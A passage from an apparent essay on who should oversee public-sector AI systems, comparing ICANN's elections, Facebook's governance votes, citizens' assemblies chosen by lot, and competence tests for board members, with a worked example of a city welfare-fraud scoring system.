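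Each region elected one ICANN director, however few people voted there. Africa had 130 voters and Asia-Pacific had 17,745, so one vote in Africa carried as much weight as about 136 in Asia-Pacific. The winner in Africa took 52 per cent, or roughly 68 votes. The designers accepted this because a single worldwide ballot could have let a few populous or well-connected countries take every seat. They expected a later election for four more seats to give every voter equal weight, but ICANN never held it.

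The designers also worried about capture, since a company or a well-organised group could sign up its own supporters. Dividing the vote into regions made it harder to win all five seats, but a hundred loyal members would probably have been enough to win Africa's. In Asia-Pacific, a Japanese company and some Japanese government agencies apparently solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. The monitors learned this only afterwards, through a Japanese NGO's work. Someone also seems to have registered voters there in batches.

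The Carter Center considered the election largely open and competitive, and accepted the voter roll as a valid basis for it despite serious flaws. But it found the roll's integrity "virtually impossible" to assess, because a person with several email addresses could easily register more than once. The monitor who wrote the report had sat on the committee that designed the election, so he was partly judging his own work. He mentions the argument that the election was protected mainly because too little seemed to be at stake for anyone to bother stealing it. An AI board that could suspend a product with millions of users would not have that protection.

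### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called for an end to the elections. "The world lacks a global voting pool," he wrote in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002). He argued that governments, for all their differences, represented the public better than a few thousand self-selected people, and proposed that governments nominate five of the 15 board members. The following month, in the resolution *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002), ICANN's board described the voters as an "easily captureable pool" whose identities it largely could not verify, and questioned whether global elections were affordable. According to ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002), by June the board was considering an advisory committee for users instead. The elected directors' terms ended on 15 December 2002, and no successors were elected.

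Lynn's practical objections match what the monitors had found. But the five elected directors were a small minority on the board that ended the elections. Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, in *Public Participation in ICANN*, found that they voted quite differently from directors chosen by other means, on a board that passed 597 of its 723 resolutions without a dissenting vote. One of them, Auerbach (2002), complained in *Diary* that directors had received most of the resolutions for the March meeting only a few hours in advance. The board therefore had a reason to judge the elections harshly, though this doesn't prove that it wanted to get rid of awkward colleagues. Klein (2001), in *The feasibility of global democracy*, had concluded that the elections worked well enough to justify spending money on improving them.

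ICANN's online forums were a poor substitute for elections. Palfrey and colleagues found no strong relationship between public comments and the board's decisions. One per cent of the forum's users wrote 35 per cent of the posts. A comment page needs no voter roll, but a few persistent people can dominate it even more easily than an election.

### Facebook's votes and the 30 per cent rule

Facebook could let everyone with an account vote, so it didn't have to build a voter roll. In April 2009, two months after users protested against changes to its terms of service, it asked them to choose between its old governing documents and new ones. It said it would treat the result as binding only if at least 30 per cent of active users voted. It held two more votes under this rule in 2012. The table combines figures from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), the Benton Institute's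 *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and the company's own announcement of the final result.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share supporting the company's proposal | Votes needed to bind the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 74% | About 60 million | Proposal adopted |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 13% | About 270 million | Proposal adopted |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 12% | About 300 million | Proposal adopted |

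Turnout never came close to the threshold. In 2009 it was 0.32 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), but Facebook waived the threshold because the voters had agreed with the company. In 2012 voters disagreed with Facebook, and it enforced the threshold. The June vote took place only because an advocacy group led by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had helped generate more than 7,000 comments on the proposed privacy policy (Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote*).

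In December 2012, Facebook asked its users to vote on changes that included abolishing such votes. The company emailed more than a billion people about the ballot, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Users opposed the changes by 589,141 votes to 79,731, but Facebook adopted them the next day. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage explained for the company that fewer than 1 per cent of users had taken part, and that users' written comments had already led to some clearer wording on privacy controls and data sharing.

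Facebook argued, correctly, that the threshold became harder to reach as its membership grew (eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*), but the company had set the threshold. In 2009 it said it would consider lowering it (the Associated Press' *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, 2009), but three years later the figure was still 30 per cent. For the December 2012 vote to bind the company, about 450 times as many people would have had to vote as did.

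A turnout threshold has the sensible purpose of stopping a small, organised group from deciding for everyone else, but it also makes staying at home a tactic. Suppose a service has a million users, and a vote binds the company only if at least 30 per cent of them take part. If 200,000 people vote against a change and 110,000 vote for it, turnout is 31 per cent and the change fails. If 20,000 of the supporters stay at home instead, turnout drops to 29 per cent, and the company can ignore the result and make the change.

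One remedy is to count opponents instead of turnout. A change would fail if most voters rejected it and those opponents made up at least a set share of all users. Supporters would then gain nothing by abstaining. The share would have to be low enough to reach, since even 1 per cent of Facebook's users in 2012 was about 10 million people.

### How choice by lot works

Facebook's 668,872 voters had selected themselves, so their votes were a poor guide to what the other billion users thought. A random sample of 1,000 users, if all of them had answered, would usually have measured opinion to within about three percentage points. Choice by lot, also called sortition, likewise picks a body's members at random from the population, then gives them time to study a question before they answer it.

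Suppose the city wants a panel of 50 residents to consider its welfare system. It posts invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 500 people accept. Perhaps 300 of these volunteers have degrees, although only a third of the city's adults do. The organisers therefore hold a second draw, picking about 17 members from the 300 graduates and 33 from the other 200 volunteers. They balance age, sex and district in the same way.

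Statisticians then brief the members on the error rates, the welfare department and its critics make their cases, and the members question all of them. The members discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, who try to keep confident speakers from taking over. The whole panel then votes on its recommendations and sends them to the city council, with reasons and any dissenting views.

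The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, followed these steps on a larger scale. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that its organisers drew 150 people by lot and balanced them by sex, age, education, social background, province and type of locality. Members received pay, including compensation for lost earnings, and met for seven sessions over several months to decide how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They split into five groups on subjects such as transport and housing, helped by legal and technical experts, and produced 149 proposals.

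Organisers of a lottery still have to decide who counts as the public, because they must draw names from a list of residents, users or some other group. But a lottery makes that decision easier to carry out. ICANN could not verify tens of thousands of voters, but checking the identities of a few hundred people is feasible. A global panel could also give Africa almost a fifth of the seats, in proportion to its population, regardless of how many Africans heard about an election.

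### What a lottery gains and loses

People chosen by lot have no campaign to pay for. The parent of the Arizona electricity company could not have funded a campaign for panel members whose names nobody knew before the draw. But others can put pressure on members once they are known. Activists lobbied members of the French convention near its meeting place, and Ter-Minassian reports that media attention added to the strain.

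Panel members also have the time and a reason to learn. A single voter is very unlikely to change the result of an election, so most people sensibly spend little time studying the issues. A member of a 50-person panel has real influence and a paid weekend to read the figures. She also has much less reason to pander, because she doesn't have to please an uninformed majority to keep her seat.

Members never face re-election, which is also a weakness, since voters cannot remove them for a careless recommendation. An organiser can require them to publish their reasons, but this only partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because they still face hardly any consequences. The lack of consequences matters less if they only advise an elected council than if they can suspend the system themselves.

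Low acceptance rates are hard to correct for. In the example, 95 per cent of invitations produced no volunteer. The second draw can restore the right number of people without degrees, but it may still miss people who distrust the city, work nights or cannot leave a sick relative. Pay and childcare would help some of them attend. Organisers can balance only the characteristics they know about, and the volunteers are unusual in being willing to spend several weekends discussing public policy.

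A random panel could also miss the people the system affects most. If the city has 500,000 adults, its 10,000 welfare applicants are 2 per cent of them. A panel of 50 would have one applicant on average, and a more than one-in-three chance of having none. The organisers could reserve perhaps ten places for applicants, drawn by lot from the welfare department's records. The panel would then be less representative of the city, but much more likely to include someone who had been through an investigation.

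Whoever chooses the briefing experts may have more influence than any member. If the welfare department picked them all, the panel might hear a lot about fraud and little about false alarms. Members of the French convention sometimes felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with the members' priorities. A panel can protect itself by letting critics nominate half of the experts, publishing all the briefing material and allowing members to call their own witnesses.

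### What assemblies have changed

Governments have often used random selection. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cite nearly 600 cases that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, documented over 20 years. The measured effects are mainly on the participants. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a campaign document, cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which deliberation improved people's political knowledge, their reasoning and their belief that they could influence politics. These gains are worthwhile, but a well-informed participant can still support a bad policy. The same document credits participatory budgeting in Brazil with a 20 per cent fall in infant mortality. That finding doesn't show much about lotteries, because participatory budgeting generally involves people who volunteer.

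Governments differ widely in what they do with the recommendations. In Ireland, assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums that changed the constitution. Voters made the final decision, so the assemblies' conclusions had to persuade people who had not attended the briefings.

France's president promised to submit the climate convention's proposals "without a filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to put them directly into effect. Most never took effect in their original form, and the government weakened several of the main ones in its 2021 climate law. One Project nevertheless calls the recommendations binding. Parliament was entitled to disagree with 150 unelected people, but the president had led the members of the convention to expect otherwise.

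Most evidence on public input into AI comes from companies. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model gave less biased answers than Anthropic's standard model. The result suggests that public input need not make a model worse, although the project was closer to a mass consultation than to an assembly. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its models. A small internal team wrote it with input from outside experts and the models themselves.

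Meta came closer to choosing participants by lot. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It later ran two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but the results were never binding. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported more. All three companies learned something about public opinion without giving up any control over their products.

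Legislators have been cautious too. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 after hearings, seminars and public consultations, but did not convene a citizen panel. Ter-Minassian finds it unclear how much the public's comments changed the bill.

### A council to choose model constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes the most detailed recent proposal. It would have 100 Americans chosen by lot select three model constitutions, which are documents that set out the values and rules a developer wants its AI model to follow. An AI company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three.

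The members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and test how models trained on each constitution behaved. It could also recall the council if AI advanced so quickly that a constitution no longer worked. The next council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions already chosen.

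Tying the choice to contracts gives the council influence that the company exercises lacked. A company could still refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business. He also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard. If he is right, the council's decisions would affect people in other countries who could not serve on it, the usual problem with drawing an electorate from the developer's own country.

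The briefing is the weakest part of the plan. Experts from government and industry would prepare the material, so companies whose constitutions were competing for selection could also help teach the judges. Frazier gives the government's standards body a large role in vetting the material. That would probably catch crude advertising but miss an assumption, shared by the experts, that some questions don't matter. Academic critics and groups representing people harmed by AI should be guaranteed a part in the briefing.

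A skeptic could also call the council a token gesture, since the companies would write most of the texts on offer. Frazier acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults the public for show. He proposes to avoid it by making the public's choice affect what companies do. He criticises Meta's appointed Oversight Board for having no direct connection to users. The signature route could widen the choice slightly, but groups with money and staff would find it easier to write a workable constitution and gather 100,000 signatures.

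The council would also need to know whether a model follows the constitution it was trained on. Frazier believes that constitutions already work very well, but accepts that experts have not solved the problem of making models behave as intended. The standards body would therefore have to keep testing a company's models after the company had won its contract.

### Plans for a global assembly

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, addresses the lack of an electorate more directly. In August 2026 she proposed that AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should never do. OpenAI's and Google's products each have about 900 million users or more, so the companies could put the same question to a large part of humanity in a week. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months, and participants would then discuss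 it with one another online. Later, if there was time, national and local citizens' assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore accepts that chatbot users do not represent humanity. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them rather than starting again. This is not very reassuring, because women in many countries waited more than a century for that correction. Her stronger answer is that the later assemblies could include people who have never used a chatbot. But those assemblies are the slowest and most expensive part of the plan, and companies and governments would find them the easiest part to drop once they had a finished draft.

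Landemore also sees a problem in having models interpret what people said. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a values survey covering 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to flatten moral differences between societies. She suggests publishing results by region and having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements. The models could still share the same bias, so it would be safer to let independent researchers compare the draft with a random sample of the original answers.

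Companies would run the first consultation on their own products, as Facebook did in 2009 and 2012. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process. Under an earlier plan by Landemore and colleagues, the UN would have commissioned the whole exercise, and separate groups, including AI leaders, specialists in public participation and former assembly members, would have designed it. That plan would take longer to start, but it would prevent the companies from choosing the opening question.

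One Project wants a permanent Global AI Assembly with more power. Citizens chosen by lot would set goals and limits, and a technical body would turn them into enforceable standards. The group rejects the objection that democracy is too slow, claiming that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. The French convention needed several months, even though it covered one country and worked mostly in one language. One Project also says that if China did not join, a few democratic countries could enforce the rules without it because they control the supply of advanced chips. They could perhaps restrict chips this way, but an assembly that excluded more than a billion people could hardly claim to represent the world.

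Landemore asks for less, comparing her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. Campaigners could use such a text to shame a company that ignored it, but it would not help an applicant whom a welfare system had wrongly flagged.

A city could try choice by lot without waiting for any of this. It might ask 50 residents, including 10 welfare applicants, how many honest people it may investigate for each fraud it catches. Before the residents meet, the council should promise to vote on their answer by a fixed date and to explain in writing anything it rejects.

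## Scientific literacy tests and other competence requirements

Elections and lotteries do not test whether new members of an oversight body can read a table of error rates. A member who cannot may accept a vendor's claim of 91 per cent accuracy without question. A competence requirement screens for such gaps before a member takes the seat or soon afterwards. It can be a degree, a number of years in relevant work, an interview or an examination.

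### What a test could contain

Most tests of scientific literacy began as surveys of the public. Jon Miller, an American political scientist, spent decades measuring what he called civic scientific literacy, the understanding a citizen needs to follow public debates about science. Some of his questions are factual, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms or whether antibiotics kill viruses. In a question on method, respondents decide whether researchers should give a new blood pressure drug to 1,000 patients, or give it to 500 and compare them with 500 who go without. Another question, on probability, concerns a couple whose children each have a one in four chance of inheriting an illness, and respondents decide whether the next three children are safe if the first has it.

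Miller set the threshold for scientific literacy at 70 on a 100-point scale, roughly the level needed to follow the science section of the New York Times. About 10 per cent of American adults reached it in 1988, and nearly 30 per cent did about twenty years later. A city that used this threshold would bar most of its voters from its AI board.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, put more weight on reasoning in his 18-question scale, *Ordinary Science Intelligence* (2017). He kept some of the factual questions and added calculations with percentages and probabilities, and puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Overseeing an AI system also requires the habit of checking a plausible first answer.

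Newer tests cover AI itself. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) developed the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which has 20 multiple-choice questions, and tried it on 355 university students. The scores predicted how well students completed tasks with a chatbot's help better than the students' own ratings of their skill did. This is a good reason to test candidates rather than ask them how much they know. But using a chatbot well is a different skill from finding faults in a model that scores welfare applications.

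The city would need to write some questions of its own. For example, it could ask candidates for the chance that a flagged applicant is honest if a system flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications and 200 of the 1,000 are fraudulent. The answer is 80 per cent, but a candidate who had read only the vendor's headline figure, that the system sorts 91 per cent of all applications correctly, might say 9 per cent. The city could also ask a harder question, such as why nobody can count the missed frauds without investigating some applications with low scores.

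### Reliability, validity and the pass mark

A test is reliable if a candidate would get much the same score on another day or with similar questions. Psychologists express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, and Jin and colleagues reported about 0.80 for their test. At that level, about a fifth of the variation in scores comes from chance, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of all scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. If the standard deviation is 4 marks, the typical error is about 1.8 marks, so the same person could easily score 12 out of 20 on one version and 15 on another.

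A test is valid if it measures the ability that the post requires. Kahan found a validity problem in a standard survey question about whether humans evolved from earlier species. Among very religious Americans, those who did well on the rest of his scale were hardly more likely to say yes than those who did badly. When the question began with the words "according to the theory of evolution", most high scorers answered correctly whatever their religion. Many religious high scorers knew the theory but rejected it, so the original question had been measuring faith. A question about whether welfare fraud is a serious problem could have the same flaw.

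The examiners then have to choose a pass mark. In a common procedure, named after the psychologist William Angoff, experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate her chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the pass mark. The mark still depends on the experts' judgement of what "just competent" means, and even a well-chosen mark will pass or fail some candidates wrongly.

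Suppose 100 people apply to join the city's board, and 60 are capable of doing the work. Each capable candidate has a 75 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and each of the other 40 has a 55 per cent chance, helped by guessing. The table shows the average result of a 20-question test.

| Pass mark out of 20 | Capable candidates rejected, of 60 | Incapable candidates admitted, of 40 |
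|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 17 |
| 14 | 13 | 5 |
| 16 | 35 | 1 |

No pass mark can exclude every weak candidate and admit every capable one, so the better mark depends on the post. An auditor who signs a report alone should probably face the highest mark. A board of nine can outvote a weak member, so it may lose more by rejecting 35 capable people than by admitting one weak member, especially if those rejected come disproportionately from one part of the city.

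A longer test would reduce both errors. With 80 questions and a pass mark of 52, the examiners would reject about one capable candidate and admit about two incapable ones. However, a longer test improves only reliability, so it would not help if the questions measured the wrong thing.

### How the European Central Bank checks bank directors

Most competence requirements now in use rely on a candidate's record instead of an examination. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, 112 at the start of 2026, and decides whether their nominees for director are suitable. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) lists five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time for the job, and whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs.

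The closest equivalent to a member of an AI oversight body is a non-executive director, who supervises a bank's managers without being one of them. The European Central Bank (ECB) first checks whether the candidate's experience meets a threshold. An ordinary non-executive director normally needs three years of recent high-level management experience, and a non-executive chair needs ten years of relevant experience. If the candidate meets the threshold, the ECB usually presumes she has enough experience.

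A candidate who falls short goes to a second, more detailed assessment, where the bank can argue that she brings something else it needs, such as knowledge of computer systems or climate risk. All directors must know the basics of banking, including risk management and how to interpret a bank's accounts, but the ECB lets some learn them through training after they start. A welfare applicant nominated to the city's AI board would fail the first step because she has never managed anything. At the second step, the city could argue that she knows what an investigation is like for an honest person, and offer her a course in statistics.

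The ECB also assesses board members' knowledge collectively. According to Mondaq's *Knowledge on information and communication technology and security*, the ECB expects every bank's board to have at least one non-executive member with recent expertise in technology and security risks, and suggests that five years' experience is adequate. The other members need only a sufficient understanding of those risks. An AI board could similarly require two or three statisticians and expect less statistical knowledge from the other members.

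In 2025 the ECB received 1,672 individual cases and took 113 days on average to decide each one. It had concerns about at least one criterion in about 41 per cent of its assessments, most commonly about time, experience or conflicts of interest. Only 9 per cent of its decisions came with a condition, obligation or recommendation, such as further training. Banks withdrew 30 candidates, fewer than 2 per cent of the year's cases, after the ECB signalled that it might refuse them.

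These figures don't show whether the check is strict. A lenient regime could produce few refusals, but so could a strict one, because banks know the thresholds and may not nominate people who would fail. The figures also don't measure how well the approved directors later supervised their banks. The banks still choose the candidates, and if a vendor could nominate the members of an AI oversight body in this way, it could look for people who met every threshold and were unlikely to cause trouble.

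### India's examination for company directors

India has a written test for independent directors, who sit on a company's board without managing the company and are supposed to question what its managers do. Candidates join an official databank and, unless exempt, must pass an online examination. The Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs' *Self-Assessment Test* lists its subjects as company law, securities law, basic accountancy and corporate governance.

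The government has relaxed the rules since it introduced them in October 2019. The original pass mark was 60 per cent, according to SCC Online, and candidates had one year to reach it. People who had been directors or senior managers for at least ten years were exempt (Eastern Mirror's *Govt. to introduce online proficiency assessment test for independent dirs* (2019)). The Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Companies (Appointment and Qualification of Directors) Fifth Amendment Rules, 2020* (2020) gave candidates two years to pass and lowered the service required for exemption to three years. The pass mark is now 50 per cent. Some senior officials are also exempt, as are lawyers, accountants and company secretaries with ten years in practice.

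Anyone who doesn't pass in time loses their place in the databank. They can apply to have it restored, and then have another year to pass, according to India Briefing's *India Allows Independent Directors to Retake Online Self-Assessment Proficiency Test*.

The exemptions probably kept some experienced people in the databank, but they rest on the assumption that someone who has sat on a board for three years knows the law, and they would cover even a director who spent those years approving whatever the managers proposed.

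Candidates can also take the test as often as they like, with a gap of one day between attempts. In the city's 20-question test, an incapable candidate has a 13 per cent chance of reaching the pass mark of 14. If she could keep trying with new questions, she would have an even chance of passing within five attempts without learning anything. Real candidates do learn from their mistakes, so unlimited attempts make sense if the aim is to get directors to study company law, but much less sense if it is to keep unsuitable people out.

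### AI literacy in the EU's law

Article 4 is one of two competence rules in the EU's AI Act. It originally required companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and users must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

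The preamble justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Both reasons are plausible, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has little need for trained auditors. But under the amendment, a welfare department could also run a course that nobody understood and still argue that it had complied. The amendment requires the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives, and these could develop into a shared syllabus.

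The second rule is stricter. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which include many of those used to decide on welfare benefits, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment kept this wording but postponed the duty, which will apply to welfare systems from 2 December 2027. Laux observed that the draft Act did not specify which qualifications or certificates overseers should have, and the final text doesn't either. He thought a law covering so many kinds of AI might not be able to do more.

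The Act therefore leaves the city to decide what competence means for its own officials, and it sets no requirement for outsiders on a board like the one the city is considering.

### Nine members and one signal from the vendor

A modest improvement in each member's judgement can make a group's majority vote much more reliable. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote would be right. Suppose nine board members vote on whether the welfare system flags honest women more often than honest men, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9,*k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), where C(9,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding the results for *k* = 5 to 9 gives a 73 per cent chance that the majority is right. If training raises each member's chance to 70 per cent,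 the majority's chance rises to 90 per cent.

One expert can improve a board's decisions even if she persuades none of her colleagues. If eight members are each right 60 per cent of the time and the ninth, an expert, is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time. This supports the ECB's practice of requiring specialist knowledge from some directors and only a basic understanding from the rest.

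Condorcet's theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Each member is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Members make their mistakes independently of one another.
- They vote for the answer they believe to be true, and the majority decides.

The theorem does not apply to how many honest people the city may investigate for each fraud it catches, because that question has no correct answer. On factual questions, if members are more often wrong than right, a majority vote is less accurate than any one of them. Nine members who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach the correct majority decision only 27 per cent of the time.

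Independence is the hardest assumption to meet in practice. Suppose the nine trained members, each right 70 per cent of the time, get a summary of the evidence from the vendor before every vote, and the summary points to the correct answer 60 per cent of the time. In half of the votes, all nine follow the summary, and the board is right 60 per cent of the time. In the other half, they vote independently, and the board is right 90 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 75 per cent. Training had raised the board's accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, so the shared summary removes nearly all of that gain.

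If the more skilled members followed the vendor in more than about 56 per cent of votes, they would do worse than nine less skilled members who worked independently. A city with a limited budget might therefore benefit more from giving members their own access to the system's logs than from raising the pass mark. It could also ask members to write down their conclusions before reading the vendor's summary or hearing one another's views.

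### What judges understand about error rates

The calculation assumes that better-informed members are more often right. Courts are a natural place to look for evidence, because judges regularly have to assess science they never studied. In its 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable expert evidence out of court, and many states adopted similar rules. The Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether a test could prove the expert's theory false (falsifiability) and how often the expert's method gives a wrong result.

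In *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of 400 state judges. Although the judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability and 4 per cent error rates.

In *Admissibility of Scientific Evidence Under Daubert*, Billauer (2016) argues that falsifiability is a poor way to separate good science from bad and has led courts to bad decisions. If she is right, a judge's inability to define the term may matter less than it seems. The result on error rates is harder to excuse, and error rates are also the first thing an AI oversight body has to understand.

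Training may help. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports a later survey in which judges with more extensive training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more evidence. But these are the judges' own accounts, and those who already cared about science may have sought out more training. Excluding more evidence is also an improvement only if the excluded evidence was unreliable. On average, the judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lawyers and members of the public did.

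### When better reasoners disagree more

Knowledge might also make people better at defending what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They found that people with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed most about climate change among those who scored highest on science and arithmetic. If ignorance were the main reason for the disagreement, the highest scorers should have agreed most.

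A later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), tested how this might happen. Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 people a table of invented results to interpret. For some, the table described a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The untreated patients did better, with 84 per cent improving against 75 per cent of the treated ones, but the cream can seem to work if one looks only at the 223. People who were good with numbers interpreted the table correctly more often.

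Other participants saw the same figures labelled as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Skill with numbers helped these people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When it didn't, many skilled participants apparently accepted their first impression without doing the calculation. The difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was larger for skilled participants than for people who were bad with numbers.

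Later research supports the first finding better than the second. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found in another large American survey that people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided on stem cells, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change. They found little sign of this pattern for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, so knowledge seems to divide people mainly on subjects already tied to political or religious identity.

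The explanation is less certain. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) point out that people with different politics start with different beliefs about the facts. Someone who has good reason to think that gun bans work may be reasoning sensibly when she closely checks a table that suggests they don't.

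A test probably will not make an oversight body's members agree. Welfare fraud is at least as political as gun control in many countries, and even two members with excellent scores may interpret the same audit differently.

Experience with a particular kind of decision may protect against cultural bias better than general knowledge does. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked judges and members of the public to interpret ambiguous laws. The public's answers varied with their cultural outlook, while judges with opposing outlooks mostly reached the same result. Yet the same judges were divided along cultural lines about climate change risks. Members of an AI board might therefore learn more from working through old audits than from a general science course.

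### Experts on bank boards and graduates in office

Evidence from bank boards suggests that expertise does not always produce caution. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the years before 2007. These banks performed slightly better than others before the financial crisis and considerably worse during it.

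Minton and colleagues think that the experts supported the risks because shareholders could expect to gain from them. They found that the pattern was not explained by powerful chief executives who wanted to take risks choosing experts who would approve whatever they proposed. Banks did not choose their directors at random, so the comparison cannot prove that expertise caused the losses. If the researchers' explanation is right, though, the directors understood the business and did what shareholders wanted, while much of the cost of failure fell on other people. Similarly, a statistician on the city's board who cares only about catching fraud could use her skill to help the department catch more of it in ways that harm honest applicants.

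University degrees are an even weaker guide to how people will behave in office. In *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), Carnes and Lupu compared politicians with and without degrees, using changes of national leader, close elections to the US Congress and random audits of Brazilian municipalities. Graduates did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or win re-election more often, and they were no less likely to be corrupt. The question is not fully settled, because an earlier study, *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011), found that economic growth tended to slow when a highly educated leader left office.

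A degree requirement would exclude many people for little apparent benefit. The case against a narrow test is weaker, because the evidence on degrees comes from politicians, who may have studied theology or law and whose jobs cover everything from roads to schools. Whalley found that appointed city treasurers in California managed debt at lower cost than elected ones, which suggests that relevant skill helps with technical tasks that have measurable results, such as working out the welfare system's error rates.

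### Integrity and the willingness to object

A good test can show whether a candidate can calculate an error rate, recognise a missing control group and explain why a vendor's accuracy figure is misleading, but not whether she is honest. A dishonest candidate who passes may even be more useful to a vendor, because her colleagues trust her calculations. Checking candidates' finances, previous employers and disciplinary records would catch some of the dishonest ones, and the ECB makes similar checks on bank directors.

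Willingness to object is even harder to test. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Participants who answered alone almost never made a mistake. When everyone else in the room had been told to give the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time, though all of them would have passed a test of comparing lines. Participants gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. A board may therefore need at least two members who are likely to speak up.

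The ECB's guide treats willingness to challenge colleagues as part of independence of mind, citing guidelines that ask for the "courage, conviction and strength" to challenge other members' proposals and the ability to resist groupthink. But according to a footnote, independence of mind becomes visible mainly once a director has started the job. The ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026) says that banks must keep reporting new facts that could affect a director's suitability. The ECB can then reassess the director, but one who never asks an awkward question may give the bank nothing new to report.

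An AI oversight body could use a practical exercise to test whether candidates will maintain an objection under social pressure. Candidates would read a real audit file with a serious fault hidden in it, then discuss it with two colleagues who see no problem and an actor playing a confident vendor representative. Some candidates would find the fault but drop the subject when the others disagreed, which no multiple-choice test could detect. The exercise would be expensive, and candidates would know that the examiners wanted them to object. It also could not reproduce the pressure on a member who might lose a contract, a future job or her seat by objecting.

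## Whom a test excludes and who controls it

Even an accurate competence test denies power to the people who fail it. The city would have to justify this exclusion to them and to the welfare applicants who are subject to the decisions of those who pass. It would also have to trust whoever wrote the questions.

### The right to a competent decision

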